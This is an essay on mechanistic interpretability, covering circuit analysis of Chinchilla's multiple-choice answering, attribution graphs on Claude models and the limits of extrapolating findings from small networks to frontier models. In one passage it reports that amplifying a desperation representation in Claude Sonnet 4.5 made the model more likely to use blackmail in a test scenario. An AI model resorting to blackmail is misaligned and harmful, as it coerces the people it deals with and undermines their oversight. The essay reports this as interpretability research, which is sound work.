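Three techniques carried over: calculating how much each component directly adds to the logit of the right letter, examining where attention heads attend, and transplanting activations from one prompt to another. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs made 80% of the direct contribution to that logit. When the researchers transplanted the outputs of these 45 components from a question with a different answer, they recovered most of the model's performance on that other question.

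The main steps seem to be these:

1. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.
2. "Correct letter" heads use it to attend to the matching letter, which they copy to the output.
3. "Amplification" heads probably strengthen the result.

Other heads attended to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one letter whatever the answer was. Lieberum and colleagues had considered a mechanism like an induction head, in which the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer and later reads the letter from there. The final heads attended to the letters themselves, which ruled out that mechanism.

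The researchers had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They guessed that it was a letter's place in the list, such as "second item". They compressed the heads' queries and keys into three dimensions, and this worked as well as the original on ordinary questions. If those dimensions represented only a place in a list, they should have worked equally well with other labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore appear to combine general information about order with something specific to A, B, C and D.

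When Lieberum and colleagues transplanted the outputs of the two components with the largest direct effects and let the rest of the network respond, those components mattered much less. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They also traced only the last part of the circuit and left open whether other models use the same algorithm.

They suspected that smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard. This now looks likely, since Gupta and colleagues studied misleading hints in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and those models can answer such questions. A small network that is useless for studying some ability may therefore become useful after different training.

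### Mechanisms in newer models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The method worked for about a quarter of their prompts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. Suppressing those features made the model end the line differently.

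These experiments showed that the model takes intermediate steps and can plan several words ahead, at least on the prompts tested. But the graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does.

Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues filled this gap for one narrow task by working out how the same model predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve, and certain attention heads compare that position with the line width.

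In 2026 other Anthropic researchers found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. Strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario. The experiment identified one cause of the behaviour but did not trace the circuit that produces it. Cammarata's study of neurons covers very large open models, but it mostly describes what single neurons do. The most detailed explanations are still of narrow tasks, and studies of the largest models are less complete.

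### Transferring a method and transferring a finding

A method can work on a larger network even if it reveals a different mechanism there. A blood test measures cholesterol correctly in both rats and people, although compactin lowers cholesterol in people but not in rats. Similarly, the techniques that Lieberum and colleagues took from small networks worked on Chinchilla but did not reveal the induction-like mechanism they had considered.

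Some methods are almost certain to carry over from small models to large ones. Researchers can split a transformer's final logits into contributions from each component, apart from a shared scaling factor, whether it has two layers or 80. But a component's contribution may have no simple meaning. Transplanting activations also works at any size, but the results can mislead if backup heads compensate for the change.

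A finding can also carry over when the method doesn't. Researchers could work out much of the original induction circuit directly from the weights because the network had no MLPs. They can't do this in a full language model, but such models also have induction heads.

A report that interpretability "scales" may mean only that a technique runs on a large model. To support a claim about the model's mechanisms, researchers also have to say what they expected to find and whether they found it.

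### What small networks still offer

Researchers can test small networks exhaustively because running them takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, which form about 13.1 million. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, disabling every pair once on the same prompt would take over 700,000 times as much compute in Chinchilla. Researchers who study a large model therefore have to decide in advance where to look, and may miss heads that matter only in combination.

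Outsiders also use small open models because they can't inspect the weights of closed frontier models. They can test a method or an explanation on a small model, and anyone can repeat the experiment. Large open models partly solve the access problem for those who can afford to run them.

### Each new model is a new target

Studying a large model directly avoids the need to generalize from a small one, but the findings may still not carry over to other inputs. Lieberum and colleagues studied the model they wanted to explain, and their explanation still held only partly when they changed the answer letters. Clinical trials have the same limitation. For example, results from young volunteers did not reliably predict how long benoxaprofen stays in the bodies of elderly patients.

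Researchers who study a frontier model directly also have to extrapolate from it to later models. The account of Chinchilla's circuits, for example, now describes an old model. A developer's next model will probably be more like its last one than like a toy network, since the two are likely to share much of their design and training data. Researchers still have to test whether the findings carry over.

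An AI developer has a finished model's weights before any customer uses it, so it can treat each finding about the previous model as a prediction and test it on the new one before release. Drug companies lack this advantage because they can't find out how a drug affects people without giving it to some of them. Testing the new model directly avoids the extrapolator's circle once that model exists, provided that the tests are good enough and the developer allows time for them.
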